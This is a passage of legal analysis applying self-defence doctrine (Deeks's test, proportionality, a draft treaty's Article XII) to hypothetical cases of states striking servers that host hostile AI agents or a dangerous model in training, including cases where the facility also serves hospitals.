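Deeks would have V accept the host's plan in cases of doubt. In her article on cyber conflict, she considers a host that wants to switch off the server when the threatened state would rather keep it running to learn more about its attacker, and she thinks the host's plan should probably still prevail. By that reasoning, V could not reject a shutdown just because it wanted to study the agents. If V turned down an offer that most governments thought reasonable, they would be unlikely to accept its strike as legitimate.

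In case A, the offer would make it hard for V to call a strike a last resort under the draft treaty, except in an emergency. It would not change the other two verdicts. In case C, H cannot offer useful inspections because its officials cannot enter the area.

### If the facility also serves hospitals

Suppose hospitals in H depend on the same building for their computer systems. Two accounts of proportionality might then give different answers in case B. Under Deeks's formula, the strike might be proportionate if V had to destroy the building to stop further attacks. The International Law Association would also weigh the harm the strike caused against the harm it prevented. If another blackout would probably kill ten people but the loss of the hospital systems would kill fifty, the strike would fail the Association's test. Under either account, humanitarian law would set separate limits on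 the attack.

The same comparison applies in case C if the group's cluster also supports hospitals in the region. V would have a stronger argument if the group were killing many people every week, but V would still have to count the patients who might die.

Article XII is less protective, because its duty to spare civilians and essential services is "subject to mission requirements". A government that believed a model would kill everyone would rarely call off its strike to protect a hospital. In case A, the strike remains unlawful on the other two readings, whether or not hospitals are affected.

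### If the host asks for a week

Under Deeks's test, the answer depends on how soon another attack may come. In case B, V should wait if its power grid is stable and its engineers do not expect another failure that week. If the grid could fail again at any moment, V would not have to wait while the agents kept running. But H could switch them off immediately and spend the week investigating. A strike during that week would then be unlawful, because V would no longer need force to protect itself.

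In case C, H might want the week to move troops towards the cluster. If the group was attacking V every day, V would not have to accept a week of further deaths. V could offer to help H's troops, or ask H to consent to strikes in the meantime. If the attacks had paused and H's plan was realistic, V should give H the week.

In case A, H's request for a week matters only under the draft treaty, because finishing a model is not an armed attack. If the training had months to run, V could not claim that the request created an emergency. If the training was due to finish in three days, V could invoke the treaty's exception for "time-sensitive situations" and strike at once, but it would still have to show that the strike was necessary and proportionate.
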